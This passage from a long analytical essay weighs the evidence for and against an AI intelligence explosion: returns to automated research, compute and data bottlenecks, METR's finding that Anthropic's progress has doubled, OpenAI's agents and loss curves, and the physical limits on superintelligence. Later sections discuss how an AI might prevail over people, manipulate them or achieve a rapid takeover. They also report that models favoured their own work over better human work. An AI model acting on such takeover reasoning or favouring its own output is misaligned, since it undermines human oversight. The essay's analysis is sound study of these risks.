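Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He combines it with how long skilled people took on 96 tasks that METR timed, and calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. After allowing for the part of the trend that came from extra computing power, he gets a return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

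The capability figure is probably too high. At the pace since 2023, it implies that AI takes over more than nine-tenths of the remaining human work every year. That might be true of METR's tasks, but real research includes projects that last for years and are hard to divide into tasks. If AI took over only 30 percent of the remaining work with each doubling of the horizon, which is near the low end of Tadepalli's range, the return would fall to about 1.4. Capability would still pass the test, but not by much.

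Tadepalli then drew every uncertain number at random 200,000 times. In 49 percent of the draws, both returns were above 1. In another 37 percent, only the capability return was above 1, so the low efficiency return prevented the acceleration. He stresses that 49 percent isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. He considers it a more robust result that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of the draws.

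His model leaves out researchers' need for computers to run experiments, which might prevent an explosion. It also assumes that people always keep some share of the work, and it treats an AI with better scientific judgement than any person as merely more efficient. Full automation or superhuman judgement might make an explosion more likely than the model implies.

### Computing power for experiments

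Experiments use most of the computing power in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing power for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments. If automation gave a laboratory a hundred times as many researchers but no more computers, each researcher would have a hundredth as much computing power for testing ideas.

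How much that would slow research depends on whether good thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 by looking at how laboratories responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. If laboratories readily shift toward whichever becomes cheaper, one can probably substitute for the other. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. According to Tadepalli, estimates range from no substitution at all to fairly easy substitution. With no substitution, extra AI researchers would be almost useless without extra computers.

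Nobody knows whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the leading models do. If tests on small models reliably show what will work on large ones, more efficient software lets researchers run more tests on the same computers, and computing power limits progress less as AI improves. If researchers have to test ideas at nearly full scale, each generation of models requires more computing power per experiment, which makes the limit more severe.

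A laboratory can also buy more computers. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so if a takeoff lasted several years, far more computing power would be available at the end than at the beginning. This growth would help much less if the takeoff lasted only a few months. Local opposition may slow the growth. It stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

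### Data and experience

AI also needs data to learn from. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Davidson argues that AI can produce most of this data itself. A model can invent a million mathematical problems, keep the answers a checker accepts, and train on them. It can also practise in simulated environments, as AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, did when it mastered chess in four hours of training. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that learning from far less data is possible. If automated researchers discovered a method as efficient as the teenager's, a small amount of real data might be enough for most skills.

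Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, replies that much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Running a huge computer cluster or choosing a promising line of research takes knowledge that people gain from experience and seldom write down. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed thinks developers would first need months of recordings, and their first attempt to learn from them would fail. He thinks many such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

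Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for leading AI developers, says a shortage of expert knowledge already limits how fast it can work. For example, to train models to resist hackers, the company needs people who are very good at hacking, and there aren't many of them. Transformer also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who suspected that AI would need vast numbers of examples of experts at work in every field.

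Davidson's argument is strongest for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and much of AI research is programming. The example of the teenager shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that an AI would discover how to do it within months. Reed's objection matters most for the step from a very good programmer to a very good head of research, because there is no quick way to check whether a model has chosen the right project.

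The importance of data is unclear even from the history of AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite one analysis concluding that most algorithmic progress has really been progress in data, and another finding that most of it has let developers do more with the data they have. A shortage of good data could slow the loop considerably if the first analysis is right, but the loop itself would ease the shortage if the second is.

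### Feedback from other laboratories and industries

A self-improvement loop too weak to accelerate on its own may still accelerate when it connects with others. Suppose each gain at one laboratory leads to 0.7 further gains there and 0.4 at a rival that copies it, and vice versa. Neither laboratory could sustain an acceleration alone, but the two together could, because each gain leads to 1.1 further gains in total. Burtsev shows that this can happen in a network of any size, so an acceleration across the whole field might not show up in measurements inside a single company.

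Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, apply similar reasoning to the economy. Better software helps researchers in other industries, including chip designers, and better chips help software researchers. AI also raises economic output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors led the simulated economy to infinite output within six years.

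Ord's argument about generation time applies here, because real industries can't shorten their cycles to zero. The simulation is no longer realistic at the point where output becomes infinite, but growth could become extraordinary before then. A six-year takeoff would also be gradual by the usual standard, although most of the change would come near the end.

The feedback through the economy has been weak so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. AI companies have still bought more computers, but largely with money from investors who expect large profits later.

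Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The tasks left to people limit growth at any given moment, but the limit rises as AI takes over more of them. Bottlenecks would therefore have to last to prevent an explosion. The result depends on the condition about speed, though, which Tadepalli tried to estimate from time horizons, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

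### The most useful measurement

To learn more about some of these bottlenecks, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either one alone would help very little but doubling both would help a lot, a shortage of computing power would severely limit what automated researchers could achieve. A better but more expensive test would be to randomly vary how many researchers and how much computing power teams get. Ord wants laboratories to report their generation times.

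Measuring how fast AI becomes more efficient would change Tadepalli's estimates most. Knowing this rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an acceleration, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. The model produced an acceleration in 85 percent of the fifth of his draws with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

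Current estimates of that rate differ widely. The part of past progress that didn't depend on scale was about 9 percent a year, while one estimate for the whole process of developing a model is tenfold a year. Given the recent growth in research staff, these rates would put r at about 0.1 and 2.7, respectively. The two rates measure different things, and neither is quite what Tadepalli's model requires, which is how quickly the computing power needed to run an AI at a fixed level of performance falls when the hardware stays the same.

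The closest estimate comes from the falling prices of models that anyone can download. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the cost of reaching a given score on a test of graduate-level science fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 6.8. The estimate also covers only a small number of models over a short period, and none of the unreleased systems that laboratories use for their own research. The laboratories could narrow the range considerably by publishing how much computing power each successive model needs to do the same work.

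## What the record of AI progress shows so far

Estimates of r, the returns to research, leave open whether self-improvement would accelerate or fade. Another kind of evidence became available in 2026, when AI companies published measurements of how fast their models improve and how much research AI does, and one company let outside investigators examine its internal data. Most of these measurements show faster progress, but it is much less clear how much of the speedup AI caused and whether the pace will keep rising.

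### Jumps in earlier technologies

*Discontinuous progress in history*, a 2020 study by AI Impacts, examined dozens of trends to see how often technologies jump ahead of their earlier progress. It found ten events that each produced a jump the earlier trend would have taken more than a century to match. The first nuclear weapons produced such a jump in the energy released by a given weight of explosive, and the steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, produced one in the size of ships.

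Large jumps therefore do happen, but these ten make them look more common than they are, because the researchers looked for technologies where people already suspected a jump. A jump in one measure may also change little else. The *Great Eastern* lost money, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. Measuring a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals is useful for AI because it allows a rough comparison between things as different as test scores and mathematical proofs.

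### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from METR, which investigated Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. METR studied figures on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

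The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's models therefore made roughly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. By AI Impacts' measure, they are about one year ahead of the earlier trend, which is a large change for an industry but tiny compared with the jumps of a century or more.

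Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests.

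The scores also fit a pattern that combines a one-time jump with faster progress. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models above its previous largest family, Opus. dprkay (2026), in the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that a jump at Mythos fits well if progress afterwards was also 1.63 times as fast as before, which is still a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone might show only the jump. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out, because they kept improving at the faster pace.

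Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, which is some reason to trust its judgement, but it describes its uncertainty as high and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

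### Whether AI is the cause

Progress can speed up because a company buys more computers, its staff discover a better method, or AI helps with the research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

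Epoch AI compared four measures of AI capability since 2023 and found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three. Separate trends for ordinary models and reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, fitted the data best. Reasoning models were better from the start and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. People developed the reasoning method, so the acceleration it brought is not evidence that AI was improving AI. METR's comparison partly avoids this problem because its baseline already includes Anthropic's first reasoning models.

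If AI really has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must be helping individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Suppose half of the usual growth in capability came from better software and half from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Software research in turn needs both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, so that

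research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments),

then tripling the output on the same computers takes nine times as much labour. Under different assumptions Cotra gets a range of four to nine. She raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster.

Anthropic's staff report informally that AI makes them about twelve times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR experiment with the tools of early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, though that doesn't make the self-reports more accurate. Cotra's formula also assumes that extra labour can make up for scarce experiments fairly easily, which economists have not established.

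Tom Davidson thinks METR's finding should change forecasts of when AI will fully automate AI research more than views of what happens next. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research, which makes AI more capable. Davidson now considers the first link much stronger than he had thought. He considers the second somewhat stronger, because extra labour achieved more than the strictest view of bottlenecks predicts, which is almost nothing without a matching increase in computers. But a shortage of computing power could still slow research once AI supplies far more labour than it does now, so he concludes that it "still could go either way".

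Proponents of a fast takeoff can fairly claim that the loop now works and is stronger than informed people expected. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also estimates that the current pace is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Sceptics can reply that any very useful tool raises the rate of progress once. An intelligence explosion requires the rate to keep rising, and one comparison between two periods cannot show that.

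### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. As Cotra summarises it, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its progress by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite and described it as plausible that the factor exceeded two. METR used figures from that version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so a policy that depends on it leaves a lot to the company's judgement. METR's *Review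 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

On 10 November, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore a forecast by a well-informed company and adds little to METR's measurement as evidence of what has already happened. After reading METR's public assessment, Cotra thought the threshold had already been crossed.

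### How much research OpenAI's agents finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete, without help, the tasks its researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October.

Agents' success rates varied widely by kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users as much as $23,000.

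Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, so the tasks behind the two percentages may not be equally hard. The doubling understates the gain if researchers assign more ambitious tasks as agents improve, and overstates it if they have learned to assign the tasks that agents do well.

A doubling can also look modest or dramatic depending on what one measures. Suppose a project consists of five such tasks in a row, nobody corrects the agent's mistakes, and its chance of success is the same at each step. An agent would have finished about one such project in 1,550 in March and one in 49 in October, or 32 times as many. Somebody who tracked only whole projects would see almost nothing for years and then a sudden leap, even though the agents' ability on each task had improved much more gradually. This is one reason apparent jumps in AI are poor evidence of discontinuity.

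However, most of a research leader's work takes far longer than four hours, and it includes deciding which projects get computing power. OpenAI said in September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure its success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing between, so a lower number means better prediction. In Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist published the perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same text, which came from OpenAI's own code and was kept out of their training.

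Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity for 13 models. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity itself fell by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 14 percent a year after it. The usual laws relating loss to computing power would have suggested a slowdown.

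*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong post, gives a more ordinary explanation for the change of slope in this graph, which a proponent of fast takeoff could see as the start of an explosion. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then released a model that, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, brought together two years of research. The company could then quickly use the computers it had acquired in the meantime. On this account, the old slope was unusually low because of the delay, and the new one is unusually high because OpenAI is catching up.

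Other evidence supports at least the first half of gw's explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had only slightly lower perplexity than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years through later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Lorica (2026) cites GPT-4o and its successor o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The two models had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Progress was therefore rapid during the flat part of the curve, so the steep part needn't mean that overall progress is now seven times as fast.

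Broader measures did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers proposed a hypothesis in December that models differ in how well they turn longer answers into better results. Perplexity can't capture this difference, because it measures only how well a model predicts text. Mowshowitz adds that during the period OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, which might affect the comparison. He also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement.

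Anthropic then published its own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The OpenAI data are good evidence that pretraining had not reached its limits, as some sceptics believed it had, but they are weak evidence of an intelligence explosion, at least while OpenAI could simply be catching up.

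### Real work and the standard of an expert

Much of METR's evidence comes from tests with clear answers, and AI does worse when a person has to judge the result. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that it had given six recent models tasks drawn from its own research. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

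The models' errors would matter for self-improvement. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious fault in a system that had to choose among its own proposed improvements. However, two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

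The Remote Labor Index shows a more favourable trend. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When researchers introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In Anthropic's November 2026 figures, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and the earlier GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

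Both results concern work without an automatic checker, but they support different conclusions. The index shows that improvement extends beyond programming contests and mathematics, which counts against the view that AI is merely learning to pass tests. Epoch AI's results show that work of high average quality can still fall short of what an employer needs. Each freelance project either passes or fails, so a moderate gain in quality can make many projects pass at once, as with the chain of research tasks. Even on the index, the best model fails more often than it succeeds.

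METR has found it increasingly hard to design tests that keep up with AI models. In the title of its November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. An acceleration could go unnoticed once the best models approach a test's maximum score, as they did on MMLU.

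### The burst in mathematics

Mathematics provides the clearest example of sudden change. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong analysis from December 2026, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, was resolved in November.

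By AI Impacts' measure, mathematics made more than thirty years' worth of progress at its earlier pace in half a year. That jump is far smaller than the century-sized ones but much larger than any in the general indexes. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's models improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

One explanation for the difference is that mathematics suits current AI unusually well. A computer can check a formal proof, the work requires no laboratory equipment, and a company can attempt thousands of problems in parallel at little cost. In October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given an unreleased model, mostly with a single prompt for each. A success rate of about 9 percent is useful in mathematics because failed attempts do no harm, unlike in surgery.

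There was also a large stock of unsolved problems. If many of them were slightly too hard for the models of early 2026, a slightly better model would solve a lot of them within weeks, even if its ability had risen steadily. The pace of solutions would slow once the problems within reach ran out, then pick up again with a better model.

In the December analysis, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the results people had obtained over the past decade. Counterexamples are often easier to find than proofs, but these figures don't support dismissing AI's results as lucky searches for them, and the models were producing the kind of mathematics that mathematicians value.

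Whether this foreshadows a general jump depends partly on how much AI research resembles mathematics. Pachocki thinks a similar burst in AI training methods could come as early as 2027. Researchers can check a new training method against a number, such as the loss, and there may well be many methods left to discover. But they can't test 4,000 methods by reasoning alone, because each test uses computers that other experiments need. A burst in training methods would also matter much more than one in mathematics, because better training could improve AI at everything else.

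### What researchers expect

AI researchers took the possibility of a feedback loop seriously before most of these measurements existed. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, including academics and staff of leading AI companies, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026. Twenty interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

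Seventeen described a similar route to it, in which AI would first speed up programming, then take over parts of research under human direction, and finally run whole research projects. They disagreed about what would follow, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers know more about unreleased systems, but they also have more reason to believe in the importance of their work, so the split doesn't show which group is right.

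The sample doesn't show what the field as a whole believes. The interviewers found many of the 182 people they invited through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through earlier participants' recommendations, so people who think the subject is silly were less likely to be invited. The interviewers also gave participants a definition of "intelligence explosion" that required only exponential growth that sustains itself without people. Growth can be exponential at a constant rate, so someone could accept such an explosion and still expect a gradual takeoff.

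Broader surveys give later dates. Sarma and colleagues cite one in which the median estimate for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than the median answer to the same question a year before. The median for the full automation of all jobs was 2116. Changes in wording alone can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years, and the survey predates the results of 2026.

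Some close observers have since changed their minds. In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had doubted that AI could do without vast numbers of expert examples, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change, so his forecast depends heavily on AI research being similar to mathematics.

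Ege Erdil, who worked on the estimate of r for computer chess, is more cautious. In a debate that Patel hosted two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Most people would still find that forecast astonishing. Patel and Erdil disagree about probabilities, and several more years of fast progress could be consistent with either forecast.

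### What to watch for

The simplest way to test whether AI's contribution compounds is to repeat METR's measurement. If it does compound, the pace at Anthropic should rise well beyond twice the old rate. Cotra calculates that, on a naive extrapolation of this kind, superintelligence would arrive within a year. She offers this as a reason for concern, not a firm prediction. Mowshowitz quotes a similar extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. If the pace is still about double the old rate in late 2027, even though AI does far more of the research, some bottleneck is probably limiting the gains, as Nathan Lambert expects.

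Anthropic and its rivals keep buying more computing power, which makes it harder to tell whether the record of AI progress supports a fast takeoff. Proponents of fast takeoff would have much stronger evidence if progress kept accelerating at a laboratory whose computing power was growing no faster than before. If progress instead slowed whenever computing power ran short, however many AI researchers were available, that would strengthen the sceptics' case.

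OpenAI's loss curve should soon show which of the two explanations of its steep fall is right. If the company was mainly catching up, the curve will flatten once it has used the accumulated research and computers. Catching up would not easily explain a curve that stayed as steep for several more generations of models.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make people abandon the assumptions behind a long wait: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. Both would remove much of the human work that now limits progress, though neither would prove that progress will then accelerate. Progress on Epoch AI's own tasks would be especially informative, since they require the judgement that sceptics think AI will acquire slowly. If models keep improving on benchmarks while their research still falls below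 the standard of an ordinary employee, the sceptics' case gets stronger.

The public may see these signs late. Half of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected companies to release them. The wish not to help competitors came up in 12 of the 25 interviews, and the shortage of computers, which a company could use either for its own research or for its customers, came up in 10. METR's evidence of acceleration already relied partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic could use.

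## How much power intelligence can give

The remaining claim in the omnipotence assumption, that great ability amounts to unlimited power, is the easiest of the four to refute, because there are things no mind could predict or compute, however intelligent. But refuting it is only partly reassuring, since an AI could prevail over people without being all-powerful.

### Small errors that grow

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, explain why no machine could do this, even with unlimited memory and computing power. Some systems are chaotic, which means that a small uncertainty about their present state grows exponentially and eventually makes forecasts useless. Some uncertainty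 is unavoidable, because no instrument measures perfectly and quantum physics guarantees uncertainty at the scale of atoms. Weather simulations, for example, do worse after about ten days than a guess based on the local historical climate.

Suppose a forecast starts with an error of 1 unit, the error doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches about 1,000 units. Ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024, so the forecast lasts ten days. In general,

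useful days = log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error)

If better instruments made the starting error a thousand times smaller, the forecast would last only ten days longer, and another thousandfold improvement would add only ten more. Forecasting a year ahead would require shrinking the original error by a factor of about 10 to the power of 107, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

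*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) reports a similar calculation for a simple chaotic equation, in which the position each second is the square of the previous position, minus 1.9. When the starting position was wrong by one ten-billionth of a metre, the forecast stayed usable for 49 seconds. Making the error a million times smaller extended this only to 74 seconds. Even an error close to the smallest distance that physics allows anyone to measure would extend the forecast to only about three times the original 49 seconds.

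Some features of chaotic systems are still predictable. In that equation the position always stays between −2 and 2, which even crude measurements would show. Similarly, nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer on average than January. Heninger and Johnson add that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed. In some of these systems, though, even the averages change unpredictably.

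Human forecasters had not reached the limit of how well hurricanes can be predicted. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that a Google DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), Michael Lowry found that the model had predicted storms' paths five days ahead up to 30 percent better than the official American forecasts.

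An extra day of warning can make an evacuation more orderly, but it is a small gain, roughly what one would expect if chaos lets even a much better forecaster see only a little further ahead. One specialised model can't show how much better a superintelligence would do, but local weather forecasts may not be able to extend much further. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites meteorologists who put the ultimate limit at 15 or 16 days, however good the data.

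### Planning without a forecast

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes from such calculations that superintelligent machines might be only marginally more capable than people. This conclusion rests on the assumption that intelligence is mainly for predicting the future and planning around those predictions, so extra intelligence would help little if better prediction is nearly impossible.

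The weakness of this argument is that good plans often don't require a forecast. For example, people build roofs to keep out rain without knowing next month's weather. In the LessWrong discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one participant replied that a capable AI asked to solve a problem would find plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. Another took up the example of pinball, where expert players keep the ball in the parts of the table where they can control it.

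A planner can also keep updating a forecast with new measurements. In the example of the doubling error, the forecast fails after ten days only if nobody measures again. If someone measures every day, with the original error of 1 unit, the error never exceeds 2. A ship can therefore cross an ocean even though nobody could have forecast every wave when it left port.

A participant in the discussion observed that this kind of control over a chaotic system lasts only while the controller stays in contact with it. Other agents who react quickly can also cancel out a small push, even if they are much less intelligent than whoever gave it. So where prediction fails, an AI's speed and access to the world may matter more than the depth of its reasoning.

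Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which might make people harder to manipulate. A sceptical reader answered that ordinary manipulators already succeed without being superintelligent. Both points seem right, because unpredictability protects us better against elaborate plots than against crude methods used on a large scale. A fraudster who emails a million people doesn't need to know which hundred will reply, but someone whose plan requires a particular guard to open a particular door at midnight has a much harder task.

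Another participant objected that Heninger and Johnson had conflated the claim that a superintelligence would not be omniscient with the claim that it might have little room to surpass us. He imagined an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually smart people working together and thinking a hundred times as fast as we do. He argued that such an AI still couldn't forecast the weather a year ahead, but would be vastly more capable than humanity.

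### Room above human experts

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* examines what makes people experts, to estimate how far an AI could surpass us. People become skilled where events follow stable patterns and they quickly learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters and chess masters get this feedback and perform well, while stockbrokers and parole officers mostly don't get it, and experience helps them little. In a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-range political forecasts.

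An AI might do no better in some of these fields, because there may be no patterns to learn. But a field can look hopeless only because people lack the right theory or instruments. Weather forecasting, for example, was largely guesswork before modern meteorology.

Tetlock's later research suggests that people are well short of the limit of prediction even in politics, at least over periods of less than a year. He ran a forecasting contest and called the most accurate participants superforecasters. Sotala reports that their predictions 300 days ahead were better than other participants' predictions 100 days ahead. In the chaotic equation, looking three times as far ahead required measurements more than 10^25 times as precise. The superforecasters had no such measurements, so the other participants must have been limited mainly by their reasoning and effort.

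Sotala expects machines to extend this advantage partly by having more working memory. When people imagine how a situation will develop, they usually consider about three causes and six steps. Software can track thousands of variables, though combining many kinds of knowledge in one simulation would take a lot of computing power.

He also cites a fifty-year American study of exceptionally talented young people. Among those in the top 1 percent of ability, 3.8 percent of the lowest quarter later earned a patent, compared with 7.5 percent of the highest quarter. In a group chosen for ability found in only one in 10,000 people, 19 percent did. Greater intelligence evidently keeps helping even near the top of the human range, although talented children also tend to get better schooling and, later, better jobs. But even in the most select group, about four in five had no patent, which fits Chollet's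 observation that most people with exceptional IQs do nothing exceptional.

Sotala concludes that no AI could write a master plan covering every contingency, as geniuses do in films, but that it might still learn from events and respond to them faster than its human opponents. A chess master likewise wins without working out the whole game at the first move.

His 2016 draft went further and said that takeovers within days or weeks were plausible, mainly because he had found no reason why they must take longer. Not finding a reason is weak evidence that they could happen so quickly. The abstract of his revised manuscript left out the timescale.

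### What no algorithm can do

Proven limits on computation would apply to a superintelligence just as they apply to us. A recent example concerns the Fourier transform, a calculation that separates a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies. Medical scanners and mobile phones use it constantly. The standard method since 1965, the fast Fourier transform, needs about N log N operations for N samples.

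On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that about N √(log N) operations are enough and that no method can do substantially better. The result holds for linear circuits, in which each step takes two numbers that are already available and adds them in any proportions (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*).

For a million samples, the logarithm is about 20 and its square root about 4.5. Apart from constant factors, the old method needs about 20 million operations and the best possible method about 4.5 million. A designer of unlimited intelligence could therefore make this calculation four or five times as efficient, but not a thousand times. Maier expects real devices to keep using the old method, because the new one may have awkward constants and the model ignores the work of moving data.

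The proof of a limit surprised specialists more than the faster method did. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, calls the proof "the real shock". Earlier proofs relied on extra restrictions, such as a cap on the size of the constants in the circuit.

OpenAI released a similar result the same day about multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The minimum work grows as the table's width to the power of 9/4, so doubling the width multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in schools. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), researchers had long conjectured that multiplying matrices could take almost as little work as writing the numbers down, so that doubling the width would multiply the work by only about 4.

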